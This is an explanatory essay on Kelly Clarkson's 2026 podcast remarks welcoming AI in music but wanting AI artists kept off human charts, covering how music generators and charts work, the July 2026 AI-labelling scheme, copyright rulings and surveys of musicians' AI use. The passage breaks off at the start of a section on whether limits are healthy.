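# Kelly Clarkson's view that AI should be welcome in the music industry

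## What Kelly Clarkson said about AI in music

Kelly Clarkson is an American singer, songwriter and television host. On 30 September 2026 the comedy podcast *Las Culturistas* released an episode in which she said that she loves artificial intelligence (AI), that it is welcome in music, and that "AI artists" should not share a chart with human ones. The argument over AI in music is mostly about generators such as Suno and Udio. These services produce a finished recording, often with vocals, from a written request. An AI artist is a performer's name and image that somebody uses to release such recordings.

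Clarkson became famous in 2002 as the first winner of the TV singing contest *American Idol*, according to NBC10 Boston. Lefferts (2024), in *Why Kelly Clarkson chooses a 'safe' interviewing approach*, describes her as a Grammy-winning singer-songwriter who also hosts a daytime talk show. *Wywołała poruszenie jedną opinią*, from the Polish music site Interia Muzyka, lists her best-known songs, including "Since U Been Gone" and "Stronger (What Doesn't Kill You)", as well as a 2026 single, "I'd Be Lyin'", and her years as a coach on another singing contest, *The Voice*. She announced in February 2026 that the talk show's seventh season would be its last, according to the episode guide *The Kelly Clarkson Show season 7*. She has spent much of her career in singing contests, which may be why her case against AI artists is about competition.

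### How an AI music generator makes a song

The user of a music generator has a small part in making the song. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a designer from Mississippi, writes poems and releases them as songs by Xania Monet, an R&B singer who exists only as a name, an image and a synthetic voice. The student newspaper of Liberty University, citing CBS News, reports that Jones goes over a poem, enters it in a generator as lyrics, describes the musical style and clicks "create". One of the resulting songs, "How Was I Supposed to Know?", draws on the death of her father when she was eight.

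After a user clicks, an AI music service makes a long series of predictions to produce the song. The commercial services publish little about their models, but researchers have described comparable systems in full. MusicGen, which a team at Meta released in 2023, is a good example because its numbers are public.

To train the model, developers first collect a large set of recordings with written descriptions (20,000 hours of licensed music for MusicGen). One program compresses the sound into codes. It cuts each second into 50 slices and represents each slice with four codes, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. A second of music becomes 200 codes, so a three-minute song would become 36,000. A second program, the model itself, predicts the next codes from the earlier ones and the description. The training procedure compares each prediction with the real recording and adjusts the model's internal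 numbers to make the correct codes slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, those numbers reflect patterns at every scale, from how a cymbal fades to how a soul ballad tends to build.

A request puts the trained model to work. Software turns the user's words into numbers, and the model computes how probable each code is as the opening of a piece that fits them. A weighted random draw picks one. The model then repeats the step with that choice added to what came before, thousands of times over, until a decoder turns the whole sequence back into sound. Because of the random draw, the same request gives a different song each time. (Some generators work differently: they start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, with the description steering each one.)

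MusicGen does not sing because its developers removed the vocals from its training music. An earlier model, OpenAI's Jukebox (2020), could sing. It was trained on songs paired with their lyrics, so it learned which sounds go with which words and could sing new lyrics. It generated the voice and instruments together as a single piece of audio. People can use such a system without being able to sing or play, but training it requires a great many recordings by skilled singers and musicians.

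### How a chart works

A chart regularly ranks recordings, or the acts behind them, by how much the public bought them, streamed them or heard them on the radio. The charts of *Billboard*, the American trade magazine, count streams, radio airplay and sales (Michigan Public, 2025). For each chart week, the data company Luminate gathers the counts from streaming services, shops and radio monitoring, and *Billboard* converts them to a common scale and ranks the songs by their totals. A paying subscriber's stream counts for more than a free one, and a purchase counts for far more than either.

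If one download counted as 150 streams, an invented rate, a song with a million streams and no sales would score 1,000,000. A song with 500,000 streams and 4,000 downloads would score 1,100,000. Labels know that a few thousand determined buyers can outweigh half a million streams, and Michigan Public describes close chart-watching as a series of "master classes in chart manipulation".

*Billboard*'s main song chart, the Hot 100, combines streams, radio play and sales. Many of its smaller charts cover one genre or use only one of these measures, so artists can enter them with a much smaller following. AI artists first appeared on these smaller charts. According to Tubefilter's *AI performers are making it onto the Billboard charts* (2025), four of them had recently debuted on various *Billboard* rankings, and Xania Monet was the first known AI artist with enough radio play to reach one of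 the magazine's radio charts. She was No. 30 on Adult R&B Airplay in November 2025. That chart counts only radio play, so her position reflects what station programmers chose to play more than what listeners would have paid for. Monet also reached No. 18 on the Emerging Artists chart, which ranks acts rather than songs.

AI artists compete with people for places on a chart. A stream of a Xania Monet song counts the same as a stream of a Clarkson song, unless the chart's publisher makes a rule against it. When a new act takes No. 30, the act that would have been there drops to No. 31.

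### The minute on the podcast

Bowen Yang and Matt Rogers end episodes of their show *Las Culturistas* with a segment called "I Don't Think So, Honey", in which the guest has one minute to rant about anything. Clarkson's minute starts at about 1:22:34. The fullest transcript appears in Stereogum's *Kelly Clarkson Loves AI For Music* (2026), by the music journalist Margaret Farrell.

"Controversial, I don't care," Clarkson began. She said she loves AI, is obsessed with some of the things it can do, and is "very into it artistically, too". But "when you see AI artists competing on a chart with humans," she said, "I have an issue," and she proposed a separate chart. She then said that AI is welcome, that what people are going to create with it musically is "really cool and creative", and that those who "maybe can't do certain things" may now be able to do them. She called it "a fun field to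 play in".

In that last part, Clarkson makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI is welcome as a creative field for anybody, including her. The second is that people without some skill can now make music they couldn't make before. Someone could accept either claim and doubt the other.

Clarkson argued for the separate chart by saying that letting AI artists compete is like "having the Olympics and then you're having robots compete with humans". She asked which of them would throw farther and answered, "Oh, I wonder." She took it for granted that the machine would win. She closed by saying that she was "down with it" and that it would be fun, but that "they" should not be competing. She objected to competition three times within a minute and to nothing else about AI in music.

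Clarkson made these remarks in a timed comic rant, so they shouldn't be read as a drafted policy. Still, her position is coherent, and she kept to it in the conversation that followed.

### The conversation afterwards

Yang said he had no idea humans and AI were on the same charts. *Kelly Clarkson reveals one major concern about AI* (The News International, 2026) quotes Rogers on why this matters: "to chart as an artist is a huge deal." Rogers also brought up Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress" then making the rounds of interview programmes. Stereogum reports that in a CNN clip, the Norwood software produced an answer in favour of separate AI categories at the Oscars, which is close to what Clarkson wants for the charts. The Academy's rule is stricter, since it considers only roles that humans performed and has no AI category.

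Clarkson's remaining claims seem to come from this looser talk, since they are missing from Stereogum's transcript of the minute. In The News International's version, which is the longest, she said that "you have to be able to differentiate" between human and AI music and that "we can't lose 'human'". She predicted that there will always be an appetite for human music, "but there can be an appetite for both". In the published quotations, she did not say how people should tell the two apart, whether by a label or just by the separate chart.

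The three then touched on data centres, the training of AI models on copyrighted art, and AutoTune, the pitch-correction software that singers have used for decades. Stereogum doesn't quote anyone on these topics, even though training on copyrighted art is the one that angers musicians most. Clarkson ended by saying that all of it can be creative but that, "like you said", there has to be a "regulation of respect", and room as well. She said there is room for everything, "and you can't lose the human element".

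"Regulation of respect" is the nearest Clarkson came to a condition on how AI companies or users should behave, and it is hard to know how much to read into it. She credited the idea, and maybe the phrase, to one of the hosts by saying "like you said". It could mean laws, good manners among artists, or permission from the people whose recordings the developers used. The last reading is slightly more likely because copyrighted art had just come up.

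### Her words and the press's words

Most people met these remarks in short articles, and several of the articles shifted them.

Clarkson's most widely repeated phrase was "welcome to the table". Catlin (2026), in *This Pop Star and TV Personality*, an article for Vice, put it in the headline, whereas Stereogum's transcript has only "I think it's welcome." Each probably quotes part of what she said, since Ring (2026), in *Kelly Clarkson repeatedly defended AI on podcast after saying she 'loves it'*, prints one sentence after the other: "I think it's welcome! I think it's welcome to the table." The difference is slight, though "to the table" suggests a share in the business that "welcome" alone need not imply.

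The words "never replace humans" appear outside quotation marks in the summary above Catlin's article, and the body of the article repeats the idea as a paraphrase. In the quotations that Catlin and others print, Clarkson said that we can't *lose* the human. Replacement is about who fills jobs. Music could lose the human element with every musician still in work, if they all came to sound like the software, and it could keep that element even if many of them lost their income. The News International made a similar change to her meaning when it wrote that AI should not "swap" the human element.

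Some outlets also joined remarks from different moments. *Kelly Clarkson Says She "LOVES AI" But Has One Ask* (Sam, 2026), a post on the blog That Grape Juice, adds "There can be an appetite for both" to the end of the minute, as if she had said it then. Catlin joins her call for a separate chart to later comments about amazing science and AI not "going anywhere". Neither change reverses her meaning, but they make the minute sound more balanced than it was, since, judging by Stereogum's evidence, she ended it on the word "competing".

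Stereogum reports that Clarkson wants a separate *Billboard* chart for humans, while The News International reports that she wants one for AI artists. In the transcript she doesn't name a publisher, and her phrase "a separate chart" doesn't make clear which group would move to it. The News International's reading fits the rest of her remarks better. The difference matters in practice because, under that reading, the existing charts would stay human and AI artists would move to a new one.

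Two articles also changed Clarkson's subject from AI *artists* to AI-generated music. Comic Sands' *Kelly Clarkson Called ChatGPT Her 'Lover' While Defending AI* (2026) says she objected to AI-generated songs on the same charts as human-made music, and IBTimes UK's *Kelly Clarkson Says 'There Should Be a Separate Chart'* (2026) refers to measuring "machine-made music" separately. A well-known singer who releases one generated track is not an AI artist, so Clarkson's words don't cover that case.

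### ChatGPT and the reaction

Earlier in the episode, Clarkson talked about her own use of AI. She said she is good at staying off her phone except for "my lover, ChatGPT", OpenAI's chatbot. Ring reports that she uses it for design, generating pictures of how she would like things to look, above all at her new property. She has been "obsessed" with this since the summer and called it a "dream" for designing. This is the only use of AI she described in any detail. "Very into it artistically" may cover more than that, but she does not describe making a song with a generator or using one on a record in any of the published quotations.

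Reports agree that the public response was bad. Comic Sands says that fans were disappointed, a photo caption at IBTimes UK mentions backlash from listeners, and Interia Muzyka's headline says that she caused a stir. The day after the release, Ring wrote that the defence of AI was not going down well and predicted that the ChatGPT remark would cause some backlash. Some listeners clearly disliked what they heard, but the reports don't establish how many, or whether they were her fans or people who dislike AI in general.

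Comic Sands responds to Clarkson's enthusiasm by complaining that developers feed artists' work into AI systems without what it calls the three Cs of intellectual property, "consent, credit, and compensation". Others suspect self-interest. The radio station 98.1 JJR titled its post *Kelly Clarkson Loves AI Except When She's In Competition With It*, and Ring likewise writes that Clarkson dislikes AI when it might affect her own career. Farrell, at Stereogum, thinks the proposal is in good faith but is tired of hearing that AI is here to stay and is impatient with the argument about access. That Grape Juice is friendlier and treats the call for separate lanes as timely.

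Catlin compared Clarkson with the singer Mary J. Blige, who had objected to appearing in an advertisement for Suno. The company said it ended the campaign once it learned she was uncomfortable. When musicians feel this way about AI, a star who volunteers that she loves it will stand out, even if she wants it kept off the human chart.

### Which uses of AI she meant

Catlin also noted that Clarkson did not say how artists should use AI, whether for small production details or to generate whole songs. This is the largest gap in her remarks, and none of the coverage in the days after the episode includes a clarification from her.

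The gap matters because "AI in music" covers very different activities. A producer may use software to clean up a noisy vocal, a songwriter may ask a chatbot for a rhyme, and somebody else may upload hundreds of generated tracks under invented names. Clarkson's welcome, as she phrased it, covers all of them. She objects only to those who end up on a chart as AI artists, and she doesn't define that group in the published remarks.

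Telisha Jones is a difficult case for Clarkson's position. Jones wrote lyrics about her own life and used a generator to sing them, which makes her a fair example of the people Clarkson had in mind when she said that some will now be able to do what they could not do before. Jones is also the person behind the first AI artist on a *Billboard* radio chart. Clarkson's comments on the podcast suggest that she would welcome Jones making a song this way but object once stations played it enough to chart. It is also unclear from those comments which chart would be right for a record that Clarkson sang herself over a generated backing track.

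## What counts as AI-generated music, AI-assisted music and an AI artist

Clarkson's proposal requires a distinction between human music and AI music, which she did not define. The record industry had tried to define one less than three months before the podcast. On 10 July 2026, eight organisations announced two labels for recordings made with generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images or sound.

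### The labels of July 2026

The definitions appear in IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI in Sound*, an announcement from the body that represents record companies worldwide. A recording counts as AI-generated if generative AI made "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements". The announcement gives three examples, and any one of them is enough:

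- AI generated the lead vocal performance.
- AI generated a key instrumental performance.
- The music came entirely from prompts, the written requests that users type into a generator.

A recording counts as AI-assisted if people substantially created it and it expresses human creativity, but generative AI supplied some of the expressive elements. For this label, people must have performed both the lead vocal and the primary instruments. Recordings made without generative AI get no label.

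Besides IFPI, the backers are the RIAA, which represents American record labels; A2IM, IMPALA and WIN, which represent independent labels in the United States, in Europe and worldwide; the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys; SAG-AFTRA, the union for American actors and recording artists; and the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 180 organisations. Together they represent most of the recording business, but they include no streaming service, AI music company or royalty society for songwriters.

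The labels are voluntary. Each would be included in a track's data, and a streaming service could show it as an icon, with a capital "AI" for generated music and a lower-case "ai" for assisted music. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* compares the icons to the parental advisory sticker for explicit lyrics, which is more than 35 years old.

Three days after the announcement, no major streaming service had said it would adopt the labels, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026). Suno said it supported transparency but wanted artists, rights holders, distributors and streaming services to help decide what listeners see. The Digital Media Association, whose members include several of the largest streaming companies, also approved of disclosure but stressed that the creators, owners and distributors of music should supply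 accurate data. Neither committed to the labels. Chart publishers have been quicker. ARIA, the Australian industry body, uses the July definitions word for word, and IFPI's own chart criteria require a recording to be "substantially human made".

### Recordings that test the line

Xania Monet is easy to label but a hard case for Clarkson's view. Telisha Jones often bases Monet's lyrics on poems she has been writing since she was 24, according to AfroTech. She generates the music with Suno, using prompts that specify the speed and the instruments, as Sithathu (2025) reports. Jones said "I still had to put in the work" when a CBS interviewer called this a shortcut, according to Simpson's *Xania is an extension of me*.

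None of these accounts describes Jones writing a tune, singing or playing. Suno supplies the melody, the voice and the backing, while Jones supplies the words and decides when a track is finished. The songs are AI-generated under the July definitions because AI generates the lead vocal. They would get the same label if she had typed "sad soul song about a father" and let the software write the words too.

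If instead a person sings the lead, a band plays, and a generator adds the backing vocals, the recording is AI-assisted. It would still be AI-assisted if the generator also added a string section and a choir, as long as nobody considered those parts primary. A listener therefore can't tell from the label whether a recording has one generated harmony or a dozen generated layers.

If four musicians write a song and play every note but the voice is synthetic, the song counts as AI-generated rather than AI-assisted. People did most of the work, but the song still counts as AI-generated because a generated lead vocal is enough by itself.

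By the same reasoning, a record is AI-generated if AI generated a key instrumental performance, even if Clarkson sang the vocals. Some people will find that harsh. The definitions also don't explain "key" or "primary", so two record companies could honestly label similar tracks differently. Drums, for example, may be the most important part of a dance record but hardly noticeable in a piano ballad.

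A licensed copy of a singer's voice is harder to classify. The country singer Randy Travis has limited speech because of health problems. For his song "Where That Came From", a production team used AI to make another singer's vocal track sound like Travis, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *A.I., Art, and Copyright* (2025). The recording could pass as AI-assisted because a person sang the lead and supplied its timing and phrasing. But a model produced the voice that listeners recognise, so someone could call the lead vocal AI-generated. The July text refers to a vocal *performance*, which favours the label "AI-assisted". If the team had typed in the words and let a model sing them in Travis's voice, there would have been no human vocal performance.

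The July definitions don't distinguish between music made with a singer's permission and music made without it. In 2023 an anonymous producer released a song with imitations of Drake and the Weeknd, and it reached 600,000 listens on Spotify. Neither artist took part in it, whereas Travis took part in his record. SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the record labels covers voices in more detail. Under SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), a label must give at least 48 hours' notice of a session to make a digital replica of a singer, and must pay for the session as work time. A label that uses a purely synthetic voice owes streaming royalties to a fund for performers, as though a person had sung the track.

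Auto-Tune, which came up on the podcast, needs no label. The software measures the pitch of a sung note and moves it to the nearest note in a chosen scale, so a slightly flat A becomes an A. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) notes that the Copyright Office lists Auto-Tune among common "computer-assisted tools". People who defend AI music by comparing it to Auto-Tune have a fair point about a generated harmony or a cleaned-up vocal, but the comparison fails for Xania Monet because Auto-Tune can only alter what somebody has sung.

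Some people in music technology think that any scheme of this kind is too coarse. *We Need a Taxonomy* (2026), an article from the law firm Venable, divides AI music tools by what they do. Some assist a person's work, some generate new material, some replace an existing product such as background music, and some imitate a particular voice or style. A fifth group handles administrative work, such as tracking and payment. The article proposes that disclosures describe how AI contributed. Song credits could do this, since they already list who did what. Spotify said in September 2025 that it would support a standard for AI disclosures in credits, HipHopCanada reports. Credits would suit the musicians better, but a chart compiler would still need a cut-off to decide whether to include a record.

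### Songs that a machine wrote and a person sang

The July labels apply only to sound recordings and do not cover lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art "at this point". A singer could get the words from a chatbot and the tune from Suno, learn the song, record it with a live band and release it without either label. Jones's songs about her own life would get the stronger label.

Songwriters seem to be using AI generators. In Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026), Kristin Robinson, who covers AI for *Billboard*, said a "shocking number" of professional songwriters and producers had told her, mostly off the record, that they use Suno in writing sessions. Many also suspected that some songs on the Hot 100 contain undisclosed AI material. Their admissions are better evidence than their suspicions about other people's records, because they were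 describing their own sessions and had little to gain by making this up.

Steve Canfield, a former professional composer, makes the fullest case against omitting songwriting in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). He points out that the industry could have included it, because Apple Music already had. In March 2026 Apple introduced disclosure tags for the track, the composition (including lyrics), the artwork and the video. Apple also told its partners that the tags would eventually become mandatory for new music, according to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*.

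Canfield also gives the industry's best defence, which is that authorship is much harder to check than performance. The streaming service Deezer has built software to find the traces that AI generation leaves in the sound of a recording. But a chord progression carries no such trace, and once a person has sung a verse, no test of the audio can show whether she wrote it or copied it from a chatbot.

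This is a good reason to expect trouble with a songwriting label, but it doesn't fully justify leaving one out. The July labels also depend on honest declarations, but lying about them is riskier. Detection software might expose a record company that hides a synthetic lead vocal, whereas a songwriter who hides the use of a chatbot could be exposed only by a co-writer or a saved conversation. A songwriting label would therefore inform listeners only about the honest songwriters. It is also unclear how much help should count, since suggesting a single rhyme is much less help than writing a whole chorus.

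The societies that collect songwriters' royalties have already had to choose a threshold. ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada tell writers not to register works made entirely by AI, but they accept works made partly by AI. Canfield observes that this standard is far looser than "substantially human made". A writer who reworked a few lines of a chatbot's lyric could presumably register the result.

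In January 2026 IFPI's Swedish branch barred a song by the AI artist Jacub from the national chart because it considered the recording mainly AI-generated. The team behind the song defended the writing instead, saying that human songwriters and producers had guided the work through a "human-driven creative process".

Clarkson's Olympics comparison fits the July approach quite well, because a singer who performs a machine-written song still does the singing herself, as an athlete does her own throwing. Professional songwriters have less reason to be satisfied, since they have to compete with machines to write songs, and a machine-written song that a person sings carries no label to tell listeners.

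### How copyright law treats the same songs

American copyright law has a test of human contribution that covers words and tunes. The U.S. Copyright Office, which examines applications to register works, set out its position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Copyright protects what a human author expressed, even in a work that also contains AI-generated material, but it does not protect material that AI generated alone or that people had too little control over. Using AI as an aid does not reduce an author's protection. In 1965, the head of the Office was already asking whether a computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or had itself produced the expression.

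The Office decides each case on its facts, but it concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. One of its examples is an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists what the prompt left open: the cat's breed, colouring and pose, the clothes under the robe, and an out-of-place human hand. A prompt for a soul ballad leaves far more open, including the melody and how the singer delivers each line.

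Laurie Spiegel, a composer who has written music software since the 1970s, said on Science Friday that prompting is a very indirect way of making music, much like pencilling dots on staff paper. Her comparison could serve as an objection to the Office's position, since composers also give instructions to others and wait to hear the result, and nobody doubts that they are authors. But a score fixes the notes, so two orchestras that play from it will produce recognisably the same piece, while two runs of the same prompt produce different songs. On this point the Office seems right about generators as they work now, though a generator that followed detailed instructions closely would weaken its argument.

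Jones does better under this test than under the July labels. The Office accepts that people who put their own work into a generator keep authorship of whatever part of it is perceptible in the output. Her lyrics are perceptible in every Xania Monet song, so the words are hers. Her prompts for speed and instruments probably give her no copyright, which would leave the generated voice and backing unprotected. According to Songfacts' *Xania Monet*, her $3 million contract with Hallwood Media let her keep the rights to all her lyrics, which are the part of the songs with the clearest legal protection if the Office's reasoning holds.

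The Copyright Office also registered Travis's recording. It describes the voice clone as an assistive use because AI served as a tool to modify a human singer's performance. The Office has registered more than a thousand works whose applicants disclosed AI-generated material and gave up any claim to that material.

That disclosure rule covers some of what the July labels leave out. Applicants must declare more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, including lyrics. So a songwriter who uses a chatbot's verse must tell the government when she registers the song, but she doesn't have to tell her listeners. She can avoid the government disclosure by not registering, since copyright exists without registration.

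The courts have settled only the extreme case, in which someone wants a machine named as the author of a picture it made on its own. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler sought this and lost, and *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026. The case of Jason Allen is closer to what Jones does. Allen used the image generator Midjourney extensively to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The Office refused to register the picture, and he argues that it applied the wrong standard. In its *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government answers that he chose his favourite from a set of machine-made images and then modestly revised it. The court had not ruled by early July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art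 Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the dispute. Other countries may decide differently. A Chinese court has recognised copyright in an AI picture because of the creativity in the user's prompts and revisions.

Copyright law can treat the parts of a song separately, so Jones can own the words even though nobody owns the voice. A chart has to classify the record as a whole. The copyright test is therefore a better guide to who contributed what, but the July test is easier to turn into a chart rule.

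### What makes somebody an AI artist

Clarkson objected to AI *artists*, a term the July announcement doesn't define. Its labels apply to individual tracks. An artist is whoever the public believes is behind the tracks, with a name, a face and usually a story.

An act is an AI artist only if its recordings are AI-generated, so having a fictional persona is not enough. Robinson expects defenders of AI artists to cite Damon Albarn's band Gorillaz, which appears as a group of cartoon characters, as a precedent, but people sing and play on its records. Clarkson showed a similar confusion when she joked that performing "Golden", from the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*, was "humans against AI". IBTimes UK's *Kelly Clarkson 'Outs' Herself as an AI Fan, Except When They Compete* (2026) reports criticism of the joke. HUNTR/X, the group that performs the song in the film, is fictional, but three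 human singers recorded its vocals.

There is usually a person behind the persona, who may or may not come forward. The Velvet Sundown, a supposed rock band with generated songs, pictures and biography, gained about a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before its page there acknowledged the use of AI. Jones, by contrast, gave a national television interview under her own name, and she signed the record contract and receives the royalties. When the interviewer objected that people who write fan letters to Xania think she is real, Jones answered that she thinks of Xania as real too, because the character is "an extension of me".

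The dispute about Jones is largely about credit. The R&B singer Kehlani complained that "the person is doing none of the work", while Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, insisted that "there's an artist behind it". Kehlani's claim is plainly too strong, since Jones wrote the lyrics. Murphy's is harder to judge. Bernie Taupin wrote the words to most of Elton John's hits and is credited as the lyricist, but nobody bills him as the singer. Jones has a similar claim to the words. Unusually, though, there is no composer or singer to take the rest of the credit, so all of it goes to Monet, a character Jones controls.

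The producer Jermaine Dupri asked how Xania Monet differed from Milli Vanilli, the duo who lost a Grammy when it emerged that other people had sung on their records (Sam Sylk's *Telisha Jones The Creator And Writer Behind A.I. Singer Xania Monet Speaks* prints his post). The cases differ because Milli Vanilli's records used human singers who went uncredited, and because Jones, Monet's creator, has disclosed how she works. Dupri's comparison fits the Velvet Sundown much better, since listeners at first had no way of knowing that its music was AI-generated.

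A persona can also have an identity that its creator doesn't share. The CBS interviewer asked Jones, who had created a Black R&B singer, whether it would be acceptable for a white male programmer to do the same. Jones hesitated and said, "if they created it", though she agreed that people were right to worry. A label on the track would not help here, because it doesn't show who created the character.

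Which songs would go on Clarkson's separate chart depends heavily on whether the publisher sorts by artist or by track. Sorting by artist would move Xania Monet to the AI chart and leave Clarkson where she is, even if Clarkson released a song with an AI-generated backing track. If the publisher sorted by track, using the July labels, that song would go to the AI chart along with Monet's.

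## Whether musicians should welcome AI as a tool

Clarkson gave two reasons for welcoming AI in music and spent about a sentence on each. One was access, since people who "maybe can't do certain things" may now be able to do them. The other came up after her minute was over, when she said of AI, as Catlin quotes her, "I don't think it's going anywhere". People who defend AI music usually add an argument from history, which is that musicians resisted earlier machines too and then got used to them. The full case has four premises:

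1. AI lets people make music who could not make it before.
2. It is good for more people to be able to make music.
3. Musicians absorbed the earlier devices that they had resisted.
4. AI will stay, whatever musicians think of it.

If all four hold, musicians seem to have good reason to welcome AI. But "AI" tends to mean different things in different parts of the list, because the software most musicians use is not the software that lets a beginner make a song.

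### What musicians use AI for

Musicians who use AI mostly use it for routine tasks. The most common one in several surveys is stem separation, in which software splits a finished recording into parts such as vocals, drums and bass. The surviving Beatles built their 2023 single "Now and Then" around John Lennon's voice from an old cassette. They used the software to separate his voice from a piano that partly covered it, but not to compose or sing any of the song.

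It is harder to establish how many musicians use AI at all, because most of the surveys come from companies that sell things to musicians. LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025) reports on users of LANDR, which sells automatic mastering (the final polish of a recording). Water & Music produced *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) for Moises, an app that splits recordings into separate vocal and instrument tracks. Muse Group, which owns the notation program MuseScore, published *Musicians on AI Tools in Music Report* (2026), and AI Musicpreneur gives its sample as 1,200 American musicians. Tracklib, which published *Music Producers & AI 2025* (2025), has the opposite interest because it sells licensed samples of human recordings.

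| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR | 1,241 LANDR users | Any part of their workflow, including promotion | 87% |
| Muse Group | 1,200 US musicians | AI features, in the last three months | 70% |
| Water & Music | 1,525 musicians, about 80% of them recruited through Moises | "Music-related work", in the last 12 months | 67% |
| *Music Producers & AI 2025* | 1,734 producers who follow Tracklib on social media | Music production, at present | 32% |

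The differences depend a lot on who answered and what the company asked. A musician who had a chatbot write one Instagram caption could count as an AI user for LANDR but not for Tracklib. The royalty societies survey their own members and have less to sell. According to ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026), 38% of 4,274 respondents in Australia and New Zealand had used AI in their work in 2024, and the Finnish and Spanish societies found 47% and 34%. For songwriters and composers, between a third and a half is therefore a better guess than LANDR's 87%, although the true figure has probably risen since. An earlier Tracklib survey found that 25% of producers used AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *25% of music producers are now using AI, survey says*.

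In a survey of 1,194 music creators by the audio company Sonarworks and a recording magazine, about one in five used AI regularly and around half used it occasionally or as an experiment, according to Sound On Sound's *AI & Music Tech In 2026*.

Musicians who use AI are much more likely to separate stems with it than to generate whole songs. Among the AI users in the Moises survey, 71% had separated stems, 44% had used AI for practice, 40% had generated a backing track, 32% had mixed or mastered with it, 24% had generated a full song from a text prompt and 22% had written or edited lyrics. The order was similar among AI users in Tracklib's survey, where 75% used it for stem separation, 54% for mastering and equalisation and 6% for full songs. Tracklib's press release, *Global study reveals music producers are rejecting AI* (2025), reports that last figure as 6% of all producers. But Tracklib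 put the question only to the 32% who used AI, so the share of all producers is about 2%. By the same calculation, about 16% of the whole Moises sample had generated a full song.

Some uses of AI fall between handling a chore and generating a whole song. ArtistDirect describes songwriters who record a complete demo and feed it to a generator to hear it with other instruments or in other styles, going through hundreds of prompts. They then edit the parts, play new ones over them and mix the track themselves. This takes far more work than typing "sad soul song" and clicking a button, but a survey could count both people as users of a song generator.

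Producers make the same distinction. In Tracklib's survey, 57% favoured assistive AI such as stem splitting, while 82% opposed generating full songs from prompts. Of those who used no AI, 81% gave creative reasons and only 17% mentioned copyright. Since most of these producers already favour assistive AI, an argument for welcoming AI has to address song generators to change their minds.

### Whether generators let new people make music

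Stem separation mainly helps people who already make music. In the Moises survey, 78% of professionals had used AI, compared with 60% of hobbyists, even though the technology is supposed to make music more accessible to amateurs. Song generators are more popular with beginners. 6AM Group's *87% of Musicians Report Using AI* reports that 51% of the beginners in LANDR's survey used them, compared with 25% of the professionals. One respondent, who told LANDR "My singing is terrible," used voice generation to create songs without finding somebody else to sing.

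Clarkson is right that some people can now do what they couldn't do before, though it is easy to overstate how much that is. Anybody could already hum a tune, join a choir or put loops together in a free phone app, but a beginner working alone could not produce a finished record with a convincing singer on it.

It is less clear whether the record is the one the beginner had in mind. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Associative Chain*, surveyed 194 people, most of them amateurs, and asked them to describe a musical idea as they would to an AI system. Sixty-one gave a story, such as "A whale falls and all things flourish", and 13 gave musical instructions. A story leaves the musical choices to the generator, and a user who dislikes the result often can't tell which part of the request to change. The researchers conclude that people know what they want to express but not how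 to express it in music.

They also tested a remedy, a system that has the user first turn the story into simple physical qualities, such as high or low, fast or slow, strong or weak, and only then into music. In two studies, with 188 and 60 people, users expressed their ideas more clearly and felt more in control. Part of the problem is therefore the design of today's generators, which companies can improve.

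Carnegie Mellon University's *As AI-Generated Music Advances, Humans Still Lead in Creativity, CMU Research Finds* describes the best test of whether a generator improves anyone's music. Jose Oros, a doctoral student, and two professors asked 140 musically trained people to write a 15-second melody on a small keyboard. A randomly chosen group could use the generator Udio for inspiration, while the others worked alone. The Udio group's melodies were slower and had fewer notes, and a separate group of judges found them less creative.

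The experiment assigned Udio at random, so the difference probably comes from the tool rather than from the kind of person who likes it. But the participants already knew music, and they wrote only a few bars. The result is a reason for trained composers to be cautious about using a generator for ideas, but it has little bearing on someone like Telisha Jones, who has lyrics but no tune.

Results for AI are more favourable in studies of smaller, more specialised tools, mostly in how users feel. *Amuse* (2024) tested a program that turns pictures, text or sound into chord progressions. Ten songwriters felt more creative and more in control with it than with an existing AI assistant alone, but they took about 17 minutes either way and rated the results about the same. Zhuang and Li (2026), in *The influence of collaborative music creation supported by generative artificial intelligence*, studied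 405 university students in China and found that AI support was associated with more interest in making music and more confidence about it. These findings came from self-reports, and the students' confidence doesn't show whether their music was good.

*CoLyricist* (2026) comes closest to showing that AI can close a skill gap. Novices and experienced writers both used an AI lyric tool, and two expert judges rated their lyrics about equally. But the judges agreed with each other only moderately, and similar scores with the tool don't show how far apart the groups would have been without it.

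AI can also widen access for trained musicians who lack technical skills. *MusGU+* (2026) cites research in which musicians often needed expertise or help from a community to fit generative systems into their work. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) describes a composer without professional programming skills who built a melody generator from 16 of his own vocal works by explaining to a coding assistant, in ordinary language, what makes a line singable or an ending strong. He could use its melodies unchanged or revise them. Musically trained listeners could not reliably tell those melodies from the ones he wrote alone. This is probably the most attractive kind of AI tool for a professional because it is based on the user's own music, but few people have 16 finished works to build one from.

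### Whether wider access is good, and whether limits are healthy

Margaret Farrell, writing for Stereogum, rejects the access argument even if generators do everything their makers promise. She calls it "pretty lame" and adds, "Limits are good. Limits are healthy."

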